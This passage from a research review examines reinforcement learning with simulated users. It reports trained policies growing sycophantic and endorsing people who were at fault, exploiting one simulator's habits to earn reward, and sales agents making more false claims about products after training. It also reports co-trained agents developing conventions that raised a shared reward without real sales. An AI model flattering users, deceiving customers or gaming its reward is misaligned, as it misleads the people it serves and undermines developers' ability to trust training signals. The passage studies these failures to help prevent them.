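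The other well-known case involves GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update to it on April 25, 2025, and withdrew the update after users complained of excessive flattery. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

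OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than Meta's experiment. Meta varied a single weight and measured the effect, while OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the update's other changes, which included how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. Still, the account comes from the company that trained the model, and it describes the same pressure in a widely used product.

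The release also shows how approval can mislead the people who decide whether a model is ready. OpenAI's staff try out new models by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that automatic tests and live comparisons miss (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some testers felt that the update was slightly off, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports, but their instructions covered tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. The offline tests found nothing wrong, and favourable ratings from users in live comparisons persuaded the company to release the update. The same kind of approval had helped both to train the model and to justify its release. The flattery reached so many people that complaints came quickly. If the model had flattered only the 2% of users who rewarded it most, few of the people affected would have had reason to complain.

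## How a mixed population of simulated users makes a model agree more with everyone

The therapy policy that Williams and colleagues trained could single out the 2% of users who rewarded harm because it received a profile of each user. In RLVER, the policy receives no profile and has to infer the user's hidden intention from the conversation. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that such a policy validates everyone more readily, including people who ask to be told if they are wrong, rather than learning to recognise the users who want validation.

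### One training method, four mixes of users

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with RLVER's method and varied only the share of simulated users who privately want validation, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, probably because two of the eight intentions Wang and colleagues gave their users call for validation. It does not seem to be an estimate of how many real people want validation.

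The policy was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with GRPO on four conversations per user at each step. A larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, played the users. Zhang and colleagues used a fixed scale instead of GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, so that a given difference in reward had the same effect in every run. They trained three policies at each share except 12%, where they trained one.

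The test used an outside standard, the community's verdicts on 1,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had assembled the posts and taken the top comment on each as the verdict. By that measure, half of the posters were at fault. One had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The top comment blamed the poster, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

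Two language models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the policy's replies. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Warmth alone did not count. Of 52 warm replies that named a fault, each model labelled only seven as endorsements. Where two human annotators agreed, both models matched them at least 96% of the time.

### Discrimination and criterion

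A policy that endorses more at-fault posters after training may have become worse at distinguishing them from posters who are not at fault, or it may distinguish them as well as before but endorse posters on weaker evidence. Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates these possibilities.

Suppose each post gives the model some amount of evidence that the poster did nothing wrong. Posts by blameless people give more evidence on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the model endorses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, define discrimination, d′, as the distance between the two curves in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Here a lower c means that the model endorses more readily. Both follow from two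 rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

The first row of the table uses the rates Zhang and colleagues measured before training. The other two rows are invented and show two ways endorsement of at-fault posters could rise to 52%.

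| Model | At-fault posters endorsed (F) | Not-at-fault posters endorsed (H) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower threshold | 52% | 77% | 0.69 | −0.39 |
| Weaker discrimination | 52% | 61% | 0.23 | −0.16 |

Accuracy on at-fault posters is equally low in both invented cases. But the model with the lower threshold clears more blameless posters, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%, compared with 63.5% before training. A test that reported only overall accuracy would barely show the change.

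The calculation assumes that the two curves have the same spread. Each trained policy gives only one pair of rates, which is not enough to check this assumption.

### The threshold falls with the share

Training without validation-seeking users left endorsement of at-fault posters at 34% to 36%, essentially where it started. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised endorsement by 3.1 points based on Qwen3.6's labels and 4.4 points based on Gemma-4's. The users in training wrote in Chinese about their own troubles, while the test posts were in English, so the policy had learned something more general than how to please particular characters.

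Discrimination (d′) did not decline. When the share increased by 50 points, d′ rose by 0.12 with Qwen3.6's labels and 0.06 with Gemma-4's, while c fell by 0.46 and 0.69. Zhang and colleagues had planned to call a change in d′ negligible if it was clearly less than 0.2 in either direction. Two of their four comparisons failed that test, but only because d′ might have risen by more than 0.2.

If we apply the changes measured with Qwen3.6's labels to the untrained model, it would endorse about 50% of at-fault posters and 79% of the others. The untrained model withheld endorsement from 39% of the posters whom the community had cleared. Lowering the threshold for endorsement corrects some of those cases, but the model then also endorses more people who needed to hear that they were wrong.

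In one version of the test, the post ended by asking the model to be honest and say directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the policies trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points without it, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The request also had little effect on the untrained model, lowering its endorsements by less than four points.

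The size of the effect varied between runs. Among the first policies trained, one with 24.6% validation-seekers endorsed 13.4 points more of the at-fault posters who asked for honesty, while one with 50% endorsed only 10.6 points more. The effect also depended on which model labelled the responses. With labels from GLM-4-9B, a third and more lenient model, the increase was only 1.1 points for every 10 points added to the share of validation-seekers. When Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by about 20 points, but it also rose by 6 points in one Llama run with none, so the mix of users doesn't explain the whole increase.

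Policies trained with more validation-seekers also drifted further from the original model, and drift alone might have made them more agreeable. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared policies at equal distances from the original, measured by how much the probabilities of their replies had changed. The share of validation-seekers still predicted endorsement, and policies trained without them never changed their endorsement rate by more than three points at any distance.

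Common benchmarks did not detect the shift. The Qwen policies' scores on a standard sycophancy test stayed within about four points of the original. Cheng and colleagues' measure of emotional validation did not rise, because it also counts most warm replies that tell the poster they were at fault. The audit of RLVER by S K and colleagues did not measure whether the policy endorsed people who were at fault.

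### A judge that could not see what the user wanted

Zhang and colleagues tested whether taking the reward away from the simulated user would solve the problem. Instead of using the emotion score, they had Qwen3.6 rate the whole conversation from 1 to 10. Qwen3.6 was not given the user's profile or emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. They trained three policies this way with no validation-seekers among the simulated users and three with 50%.

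The table gives the difference in endorsement between policies trained with 50% and with none, for at-fault posters who asked for honesty.

| Source of reward | Labels from Qwen3.6 | Labels from Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user's emotion score | +17.4 points | +20.8 points |
| Judge blind to the goal and score | +13.1 points | +18.4 points |

Between 75% and 88% of the effect remained. Policies trained with the same judge but without validation-seekers stayed within three points of the original model, so a general preference for agreement in the judge cannot alone explain the effect. Something about the conversations with validation-seekers must have raised the judge's ratings of endorsement.

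The likely explanation is that the judge could read the user's replies. Suppose a simulated user has quarrelled with his sister and wants to hear that he did nothing wrong. If the policy tells him so, he writes that he finally feels understood. If it suggests an apology, he writes that nobody ever takes his side. A judge that knows nothing about his intention will still tend to rate the first conversation higher. The user's mood thus affects the reward by a longer path than before:

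policy's reply → user's mood → user's next message → judge's rating

The judge's ratings correlated at 0.76 with emotion scores it was not given, which fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues call the explanation plausible, but they did not hide the user's reactions from the judge to confirm it. Qwen3.6 was both the judge and the simulated users, so the judge may have interpreted the users' messages much as they were meant. A judge from another model family might have recovered less of the hidden preference.

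Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that feedback favours agreement more strongly when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. In a coupled design, the simulated user does both. Separating the two roles with a blind judge made the effect somewhat smaller here, which is consistent with the conjecture, but most of the effect remained.

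### Why hidden goals produce a general shift

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects feedback but isn't in the data the learner receives. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but poorer students badly need the information. The learner cannot tell from its data which group a customer belongs to, so it has to assign a single value to mentioning the grant.

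The value a model learns for each option depends on the form of the feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that learning from comparisons ranks each option by how often it beats the others, a voting rule called Borda count. Under this rule, if mentioning a grant mildly annoys a well-off majority but meets a strong need of a minority, the chatbot learns to stop mentioning it. Learning from numerical ratings converges on the average rating instead, so the minority's strong need can outweigh the majority's mild annoyance.

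RLVER's emotion score is numerical, and with the fixed scale that Zhang and colleagues used, stronger reactions count for more. A minority of users who react strongly to validation can therefore change how the policy treats everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though averaging gives the better result in their grant example.

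A simple calculation shows why averaging could lower the threshold without harming discrimination. Let s be the share of validation-seekers, and suppose that endorsing one of them earns 0.3 more than challenging them, whatever they did. With any other user, endorsement costs an amount L, which is larger the more clearly that user is in the wrong. If the policy cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, endorsement pays when

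s × 0.3 > (1 − s) × L

With a share of 12%, this holds when L is below 0.04. The limit rises to 0.10 at a share of 24.6% and to 0.30 at 50%. As the share grows, the policy gains by endorsing people who are more clearly at fault, though the clearest cases are always the last in which it gains. Endorsement therefore becomes more common but still depends on fault. The numbers are invented, and the theory of hidden context alone predicts that the policy will average over users, but not that the result will take this form.

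In the training conversations, the user's opening message gave little indication of their goal. A classifier that predicted the goal from this message reached a balanced accuracy of 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. During training, the model's endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71% to 92%, although these users had not asked for endorsement.

GRPO made this harder to correct because the policy rarely challenged anyone. If a user would have preferred a challenge but the policy endorses them in all four conversations in a group, GRPO has no example of the better reply to reinforce.

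Shapira and colleagues derive a related condition for a single prompt. If the original model agrees with a mistaken user with probability p, then under light training agreement changes by approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where β is the strength of training. Agreement rises if agreeing earns more on average. The change also depends on how often the model already agrees. With the same difference in reward, a model that agrees 5% of the time would initially change about a fifth as much as one that agrees 34% of the time. A model that starts out more candid should therefore be slower to lose its candour, though heavier training can make rare but very highly rewarded replies decisive.

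### What happens when the policy knows the goal

When the policy can tell what a user wants, it can maximize its reward from each kind of user separately. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the 24.6% mix by stating the user's goal either in the developer's instructions to the policy or in the user's first message. When the stated goal was validation, the trained policies endorsed at least 96% of posters, whether or not they were at fault. With other goals, they endorsed at-fault posters 5 to 31 percentage points less often than the original model did, depending on the run (with Qwen3.6's labels).

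This is the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. It mostly spares people who want honesty. When the policy could see users' goals, its endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by about 3.5 points, compared with 11 when the goals were hidden. But it almost never tells people who want validation that they are wrong. Showing it the goals changed whom it endorsed without making its endorsements follow fault more closely.

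It is unclear whether a policy needs to see the goal in meaningful words to learn to target users. In one run, Zhang and colleagues gave each type of user an arbitrary tag, and the policy did not learn to target them. But the policy Williams and colleagues trained learned to target users by favourite colour. The run with tags also settled into a different pattern of rewards from the other runs, so it is weak evidence that a policy cannot learn from arbitrary cues.

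### Models that other developers have released

Zhang and colleagues also compared six released models trained for empathy with the models they had started from. Five of the six endorsed more at-fault posters who asked for honesty than their starting models did, according to both sets of labels. The researchers excluded a seventh model because 18% to 22% of its replies were cut off.

The formal prediction they had made about two of the models before running the test failed. One of RLVER's own policies endorsed more at-fault posters, by 3.1 and 5.6 points under the two sets of labels, but MINT-4B changed by −0.4 points with Qwen3.6's labels and +2.6 with Gemma-4's. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, had trained MINT-4B on recorded conversations with real users. Its reward combined a score for empathy with a bonus for varying its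 approach between turns, for example by asking a question after a turn spent on advice. MINT-4B may have barely changed because no simulated user rated it, but the smaller MINT-1.7B, trained in the same way, did show the effect.

The largest increase, from 30% to 64%, was in Kardia-R1. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) first trained this model to imitate synthetic conversations, then rewarded it using a separate judge with written criteria for empathy. Its reward did not come from a simulated user's own score either, so the mix of users in a coupled design cannot be the only cause of such increases. The released models differ from their starting points in data, reward and algorithm at once, so the comparison shows that the problem is common in this kind of training but does not identify its source.

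### Correcting the threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue that a remedy should raise the threshold instead of teaching the model to recognise fault, because the trained policies still distinguish the two groups of posters. Other work suggests that developers can move a threshold on its own. Dong and colleagues asked models whether a tool would help in a physical situation, such as a humidifier in a dry room. They altered a model's internal activations to make it more likely to say yes, then trained the original model to imitate the altered copy. In four models, this moved the threshold with no significant change in sensitivity, their term for discrimination. Accuracy improved only where the model had been too cautious, so a developer still has to decide where the threshold belongs.

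Developer instructions can also shift a model's response bias. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that all 13 models they tested refused more readily when the instructions prioritised refusing unsafe requests than when they prioritised answering. The instructions had much less effect on how well the models told safe requests from unsafe ones. A similar instruction might offset the shift towards endorsement, but Zhang and colleagues tested only requests from the user.

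Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. The first penalised endorsement of users who wanted reflection or debate. With this penalty, one policy endorsed less, another endorsed more, and a third improved in training conversations but got worse on posts with honesty requests. The second penalty depended on whether the user was at fault. It removed all of the unwanted endorsement in one run, part of it in another and none in a third. Zhang and colleagues recommend neither change.

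Shapira and colleagues derive a more exact correction, which lowers the reward for agreeing with a mistaken user just enough to keep such agreement from rising above its original level. Nobody has yet tested it on this problem. It would need a reliable way to detect both agreement and the user's mistake, and the model might learn to endorse the user without triggering the detector.

The composition of the user pool is easier to control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers report it as they would report a reward function, and suggest adding users who reward being challenged, though they did not test such a pool. Their policy rarely challenged anyone, so the added users would have little to reward unless developers also got the policy to challenge users, for instance by including some candid replies in its earlier training.

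## Policies that exploit the habits of one simulated user

Suppose a simulated customer wants to return three items, and the reward is 1 only if the shop's database ends up showing exactly those returns. During training, the policy learns that if it asks for "all items, order numbers and preferences", the language model playing the customer writes out nearly everything in its instructions. The policy then makes the right returns, so the reward is correct. But the policy has learned a phrase that works on one language model, and it will do worse with a person who gives a vague, partial answer such as "the blue one, I think".

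None of the three causes of reward hacking in a coupled design affects this score. But the simulated user still writes half of the conversation, so its habits determine what the policy has to learn in order to succeed.

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a mild case of a policy exploiting a simulated user's habits. The policy had to question a simulated colleague before writing a piece of code. An AI agent supervising the training adjusted the colleague's settings to make it volunteer facts more often. The success rate rose, but the policy's rate of asking questions fell from 40% to 26%. The agent then reversed the change.

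### Measuring the gap

*IB-RL*, the study of telephone car sales, defines the problem as a difference between two averages. J_train is the policy's average reward with the user it trained with, and J_deploy is its average reward with the users it meets afterwards:

gap = J_train − J_deploy

The policy is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the users' messages. For a given conversation, let w be the probability that the later users would write the user's side of it, divided by the probability that the training user would. If w is 0.25, the conversation is a quarter as likely after training as during it. The paper proves that

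gap = Cov(R, 1 − w)

where R is the reward and the covariance is taken over conversations with the training user. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and 1 − w is high for conversations that later users would rarely produce. The gap is therefore positive when the policy earns its best rewards in conversations that depend on the training user's habits.

Suppose the training user answers the request for a list in full 80% of the time and briefly 20% of the time, while later users do the reverse. The policy earns 1 after a full answer and 0.25 after a brief one, so its average reward is 0.85 in training and 0.40 afterwards. The value of w is 0.25 for a full answer and 4 for a brief one. Since 1 − w averages zero, the covariance is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 0.25 × 3 = 0.45, which equals the gap. If the policy did equally well after either answer, the gap would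 be zero even though the users differed.

The proof requires that the simulated user in training could have written any message a later user might write. (The paper states this condition in reverse.) A language model gives almost every message some probability, so the condition usually holds in principle, but training may never produce a reply as curt as "Busy", which one of Chen's real customers sent.

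A policy may do worse with a new simulated user than with the one it trained with because the new user is harder to serve, so the gap alone does not prove that training caused it. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random sentences of the user's replies from an untrained 4-billion-parameter policy. With about 40% of sentences hidden, its success on τ²-Bench's retail tasks fell from 46.7% to 32.0%. A policy can also do better with a new user. The policies in *InfoPO* trained with GPT-4o-mini as the user, but on τ²-Bench they did better when the user was a stronger model, which made fewer mistakes.

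A small gap also doesn't show that a policy is good. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, a policy trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% when sentences were hidden. A policy trained with 40% of sentences hidden had a smaller drop, from 47.1% to 39.2%, but it did worse in both conditions.

Comparing how much training helped with each user is more informative. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a language model role-played the user while the assistant was trained, and two separate judge models supplied the reward. Training raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but with an unfamiliar simulated user only from 61.1 to 73.0. About 8 of the 20 points gained with the training user were therefore specific to that user.

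### One simulated user at two temperatures

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, tested whether a policy would exploit its simulated user even when the reward came from a ground-truth check. They generated customer-service tasks, each with a database and a known correct final state, and used a program to count the rows that differed from that state. The policy gained reward when a tool call brought the database closer to the correct state and lost reward when a call moved it further away or broke one of the shop's rules, so pleasing the user did not raise the score.

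Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen policy twice with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user. The two runs differed only in the user's temperature (0.1 or 1.0), which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A word that is twice as likely as its alternative at temperature 1.0 is about a thousand times as likely at 0.1. The user therefore gives nearly the same reply each time it sees the same conversation at 0.1, and more varied replies at 1.0.

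The policy trained at 0.1 earned more reward during training, and sooner, than the policy trained at 1.0. On τ²-Bench, its scores stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek-V3.2 still played the user. With GPT-4.1 as the user, its scores rose and then fell. On the retail tasks, they peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The scores of the policy trained at 1.0 held steady or improved when GPT-4.1 played the user, and eventually overtook those of the policy trained at 0.1.

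The higher training reward is only weak evidence of exploitation by itself, since a less random user may also follow its instructions more reliably and so be easier to serve. The decline with GPT-4.1 is better evidence. Scores on the same benchmark did not fall with DeepSeek-V3.2, so the policy had not simply become worse at the tasks. Zeng and colleagues suspect that it had learned phrasings that draw extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, though the curves do not show what it exploited.

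A developer who looked only at the training reward, or tested only with the training user, would have chosen the less robust policy and trained it too long. The paper's main result, 79.5% success on τ²-Bench, also comes from a policy trained and tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the simulated user, although training used the higher temperature.

Raising the simulator's temperature helps only to a limited extent, because it mostly varies the wording of replies that were already likely. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to mode collapse, in which a language model keeps producing a narrow range of typical replies. The paper reports that a policy trained with one such simulator learns narrow strategies that exploit the simulator's most common behaviour and transfer poorly to other simulated users and to real ones.

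### A negotiation scored by rules

*IB-RL* measures the gap in Deal-or-No-Deal, a game in which two players exchange messages to divide books, hats and balls. Each player values the items differently and cannot see the other's values. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. A program computes each player's reward from the items it receives, without using a language model to score the outcome.

The researchers trained policies against a fixed partner and then paired them with other models in 1,000 new scenarios. The table gives the share of negotiations that ended in agreement. The number in brackets is the average share of the maximum possible points that the policy won, counting failed negotiations as zero.

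| Policy and its training partner | With training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, trained with Qwen-3.5-4B | 86.5% (0.23) | 43.1% (0.18) | 52.3% (0.24) | 17.9% (0.10) |
| 9B, trained with Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% (0.68) | 79.4% (0.29) | 59.6% (0.19) | 56.3% (0.34) |
| 9B, trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% (0.53) | 88.4% (0.52) | (training partner) | 46.2% (0.30) |

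The 4-billion-parameter policy reached far fewer agreements with unfamiliar models than with its training partner, but the reward is based on points rather than agreements. Its deals with the training partner gave it little, so it averaged only 0.23 of the possible points, about the same as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The paper defines the gap between training and held-out partners by reward, and by that measure the policy's gap is small with one held-out model and absent with the other.

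The 9-billion-parameter policy trained with Qwen-3.5-9B is a much clearer case of exploitation. It averaged 68% of the points with its training partner but 29% and 19% with the other two models. It apparently learned to make demands that its training partner accepted but the other two did not.

The policy trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much stronger partner, did equally well with GLM-5.2. *IB-RL* still counts the policy's poor results against a copy of itself as a sign of the same problem. That test is harder to interpret because two negotiators that have both learned to hold out for a good deal may reach a deadlock, and a sales agent's customers will not behave like copies of the agent.

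### Training both sides

*IB-RL* also trains the policy's partner, so that the policy cannot rely on fixed habits. Each side has its own model and reward, and GRPO compares rewards only within each side.

In the negotiation game, the two co-trained 9-billion-parameter policies reached agreement in 92.7% to 98.4% of games with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One of them reached 98.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 86.4% for the best policy trained against a fixed partner. That fixed partner was DeepSeek V4 Pro itself, so specialisation to a different partner cannot explain the lower score. Co-training seems to have produced a more capable negotiator as well as a more adaptable one. Some specialisation remained, since the other co-trained policy averaged 0.79 of the possible points with its training partner and 0.57 to 0.63 with the held-out models.

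In the telesales task, a sales agent phones someone who has shown interest in a car and asks to add them as a contact on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. No rule could score these conversations, so a separate judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, supplied the training rewards for both the agent and the customer. It scored the agent mainly on the outcome of the call, and the customer on how realistic its behaviour and decisions were. The customer therefore had no direct incentive to agree or refuse.

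For the test, GPT-5.5 played 500 customers, each of whom received three calls. The co-trained 9-billion-parameter agent succeeded in at least one of the three calls with 89.6% of customers, compared with 84.6% for the best agent trained against a fixed customer. Averaged over all calls, the success rates were 58.9% and 52.9%.

GPT-5.5 recorded each customer's decision as a label alongside its message, so the researchers checked whether the labels reflected real consent. Two people read 200 of the calls without seeing the labels, and each agreed with the recorded outcome in 92% of them. Both readers saw consent in 80 of the 91 recorded successes, and neither saw it in 2. This agreement supports the test measure but not the judgments DeepSeek V4 Pro made during training, and it cannot show that a real customer would have consented.

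Some of the agents also made more false claims after training. GPT-5.5 checked their statements against the information they had about the customer's enquiry. The rate of false claims rose from 10.3% before reinforcement learning to 28.6% afterwards for the co-trained 4-billion-parameter agent, and from 2.5% to 8.5% for the larger co-trained agent. Larger agents trained against fixed customers also reached 9.9% and 13.5%, so co-training was not the only cause.

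A false claim about a car's warranty can persuade any customer who can't check it, so the success rate alone would not reveal the deception, even in tests with unfamiliar customers. Held-out simulated users can expose tricks that work on only one partner, but a trick that works on all of them will look like a skill that generalizes.

Co-training can also fail in ways that training with a fixed user cannot. When the agent and the simulated customer shared one reward, they developed conventions that raised it without producing real sales, and the success rate in the test fell to 38.0%.

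To keep training stable, the full method updates the customer half as often as the agent and at a tenth of the learning rate. It also sometimes pairs one side with an earlier version of the other. Without these two measures, the agent's reward began to collapse after about 25 rounds, and its messages turned into repetitive templates. The researchers removed both measures together, so the experiment does not show which one matters more.

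### Several simulated users

A simpler idea is to train with several different models as the user. *IB-RL* tests this by choosing the customer for each training scenario at random from DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen-3.5-122B. The resulting agent succeeded with 64.2% of customers simulated by GPT-5.5, compared with 62.8% before reinforcement learning and 84.6% for the agent trained with DeepSeek V4 Pro alone. The paper suggests that what the agent learned from one customer interfered with what it learned from another. This was one mixture on one task, and longer training might have changed the result, but it shows that training with more models does not reliably solve the problem.

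Bao and colleagues varied how much of the user's reply reached the policy instead of who wrote it. Some policies trained on a mix of complete and partly hidden replies, while others trained first on complete replies and then on replies with more and more sentences hidden. Neither approach clearly improved success with partly hidden replies compared with training only on complete ones.

One reason may be that difficult users make it harder to separate the effect of the policy's actions from luck. Suppose two conversations in a GRPO group go equally well until the customer's travel date is lost in one of them. That conversation fails, and GRPO discourages everything the policy wrote in it, including sensible questions.

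Bao and colleagues had the policy keep a hidden note of what the task required, what was still missing and what its last tool calls had returned. The notes made it possible to compare turns from different conversations that had reached the same situation during training. On a set of booking tasks with 40% of the sentences in replies hidden, this raised a 2-billion-parameter policy's success rate from 72.0% with ordinary GRPO to 76.8%. It also helped when replies were complete. The new method started with a short stage of imitation training that the GRPO policy did not have, so comparing turns may not account for the whole gain.

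Other attempts at variety have had small effects. Cai and colleagues mixed two simulated users, a language model and one that followed fixed rules. Success on programming tasks was 21.3% with an equal mixture, 20.0% with the language model alone and 17.7% with the rules alone. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between repeated tests. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Adding conversations with varied personas to the training data raised success with unfamiliar, difficult users, such as sceptical or impatient ones, from 21.3% to 25.0%.

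Not every policy specialises in its training user. *ATPO* (2026), which presents a method for training assistants in medical dialogue, reports almost unchanged scores when Llama-3.3-70B replaced Qwen3-8B, the training user, in the test. Specialisation can also appear and disappear during training. In an exploratory experiment by Bao and colleagues, policies trained with a 20-billion-parameter or a 120-billion-parameter user each did better with their own user after four passes through the training data, but the order had reversed after eight. Testing with an unfamiliar user at only one point in training can therefore be misleading.

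### Users trained on human messages

Prompted language models may differ from one another but all be more talkative and cooperative than people. Suh and colleagues compared simulated users that role-played from instructions with one fine-tuned on messages people sent to ChatGPT. All of these simulated users used the same 14-billion-parameter model, and the same two judges supplied the reward. None of the assistants had trained with the test user in the table, which was also trained on people's messages, but from a separate set of conversations.

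| User in training | Score with the new user (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | 61.1 |
| Role-play from instructions | 73.0 |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 74.7 |
| Role-play with varied personas | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 82.8 |

Varied personas helped, but they closed less than half the gap between basic role-play and the fine-tuned user. In a separate test on real users' requests, a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, while a larger fine-tuned user did. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also did at least as well with each role-playing user as the assistants trained with that role-playing user.

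The new test user may have favoured the assistant whose training user most resembled it. A study with 283 people avoids this problem. Participants working on a piece of writing preferred the assistant trained with basic role-play to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance, and the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user in 58.1%.

In the telesales experiments, training against a simulated customer fine-tuned on real sales calls produced a better 4-billion-parameter agent than training against DeepSeek V4 Pro, but a worse 9-billion-parameter agent. The smaller agent succeeded with 37.2% of test customers when trained against the fine-tuned customer and 22.4% when trained against DeepSeek. For the larger agent, the rates were 78.8% and 84.6%. The test customer was a prompted model, GPT-5.5, so these results do not show which agent would do better with real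 buyers.

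## Making the simulated user a more accurate rater

A developer can keep the simulated user as the source of reward and try to improve its ratings. Training it on records of how people reacted to an assistant should make its ratings more like theirs. Showing it what happened after the conversation should make its ratings better informed.

### A hidden evaluation before each message

RLVER's simulated user is a general-purpose model instructed to track a character's emotions. Naous and colleagues instead fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models, with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, to write a hidden evaluation of the assistant's latest reply before each user message. The evaluation contains a first-person thought, a verdict on whether the reply followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, and a reaction (critique, praise or neutral). If the reaction is critique or praise, a summary of two to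 five words follows, such as "Missing JSON format".

In one example, a user wants to build a browser extension. The assistant misunderstands, so its reply gets a hidden rating of 2 and the user writes "try something different". The next reply produces an error, so it gets a 1 and the user pastes in the error message. A later reply gets a 5 with a neutral reaction, and the user asks for a working example of a file. If these were the only three replies, the reward for the conversation would be their average rating, 2.67. Hidden ratings can be useful in cases like the third reply, where the user's next message contains no praise to show that the reply was good.

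The training conversations came from WildChat, a public archive of conversations between people and ChatGPT. These people had not rated the replies, so Gemini 3.1 Pro read each conversation up to and including the user's next message and inferred the evaluation that would explain that message. The simulated user then learned to predict the evaluation without seeing the next message.

This gave 238,636 evaluations, but people had criticised the assistant in only 14% of these turns and praised it in 1%. In the rest, Gemini had to infer a rating from a follow-up question or a change of subject. The last reply in each conversation has no evaluation, because no user message follows it. The simulated user therefore learned nothing from the replies after which people left, whether they had what they needed or had given up.

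Gemini's instructions also limited the thoughts to things an ordinary person could check at a glance, such as format, length and whether the reply covered every part of the request. This is realistic, but a simulated user that imitates people more closely will also miss the errors they miss, so a confident factual error can still get a 5.

### Agreement with real ratings

Naous and colleagues compared the simulated users' ratings with people's own on the 909 conversations in *SimulatorArena* (2025), in which people worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document and then rated the assistant. The table gives the rank correlation between people's ratings and the simulated user's average rating per turn. The prompted models received instructions to play a user but no special training.

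| Size of simulated user | Prompted | Trained with hidden evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

The improvement was statistically significant at the two smaller sizes but not at 27 billion parameters, and for the mathematics conversations alone it was not significant at any size. The prompted models improved with size, while the trained ones hardly changed. Training therefore seems mainly to have brought small models up to the level of a larger one. That is still useful because the simulated user has to write and rate in every training conversation, and a smaller model needs less compute to do so.

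A correlation of about 0.4 is modest. *SimulatorArena* reports a correlation of 0.7 for simulated users given a profile of the person's background and writing style, whereas Naous and colleagues' models had only the conversation.

The trained models also missed many of the complaints that real users made. In a test on other WildChat conversations, the 4-billion-parameter simulated user criticised the assistant in 55% of the turns where the real user had done so. The figure was 42% for the prompted version and 59% for a version trained only on people's messages, without hidden evaluations. Naous and colleagues suggest that writing a thought first makes the model less likely to criticise. The thoughts did not make the ratings more accurate either. The ratings from a 12-billion-parameter version that wrote no thoughts correlated slightly better with Gemini's estimates than the full version's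 did (0.45 against 0.43), although its messages were less realistic.

### The simulated user's rating against a judge's

Naous and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant in three-turn conversations with 4-billion-parameter simulated users. The reward was the average rating per turn, either from the simulated user or from a separate judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that also scored every reply. They tested the assistant on the checklists mentioned earlier, using Gemini 3.1 Pro to check which requirements each reply met.

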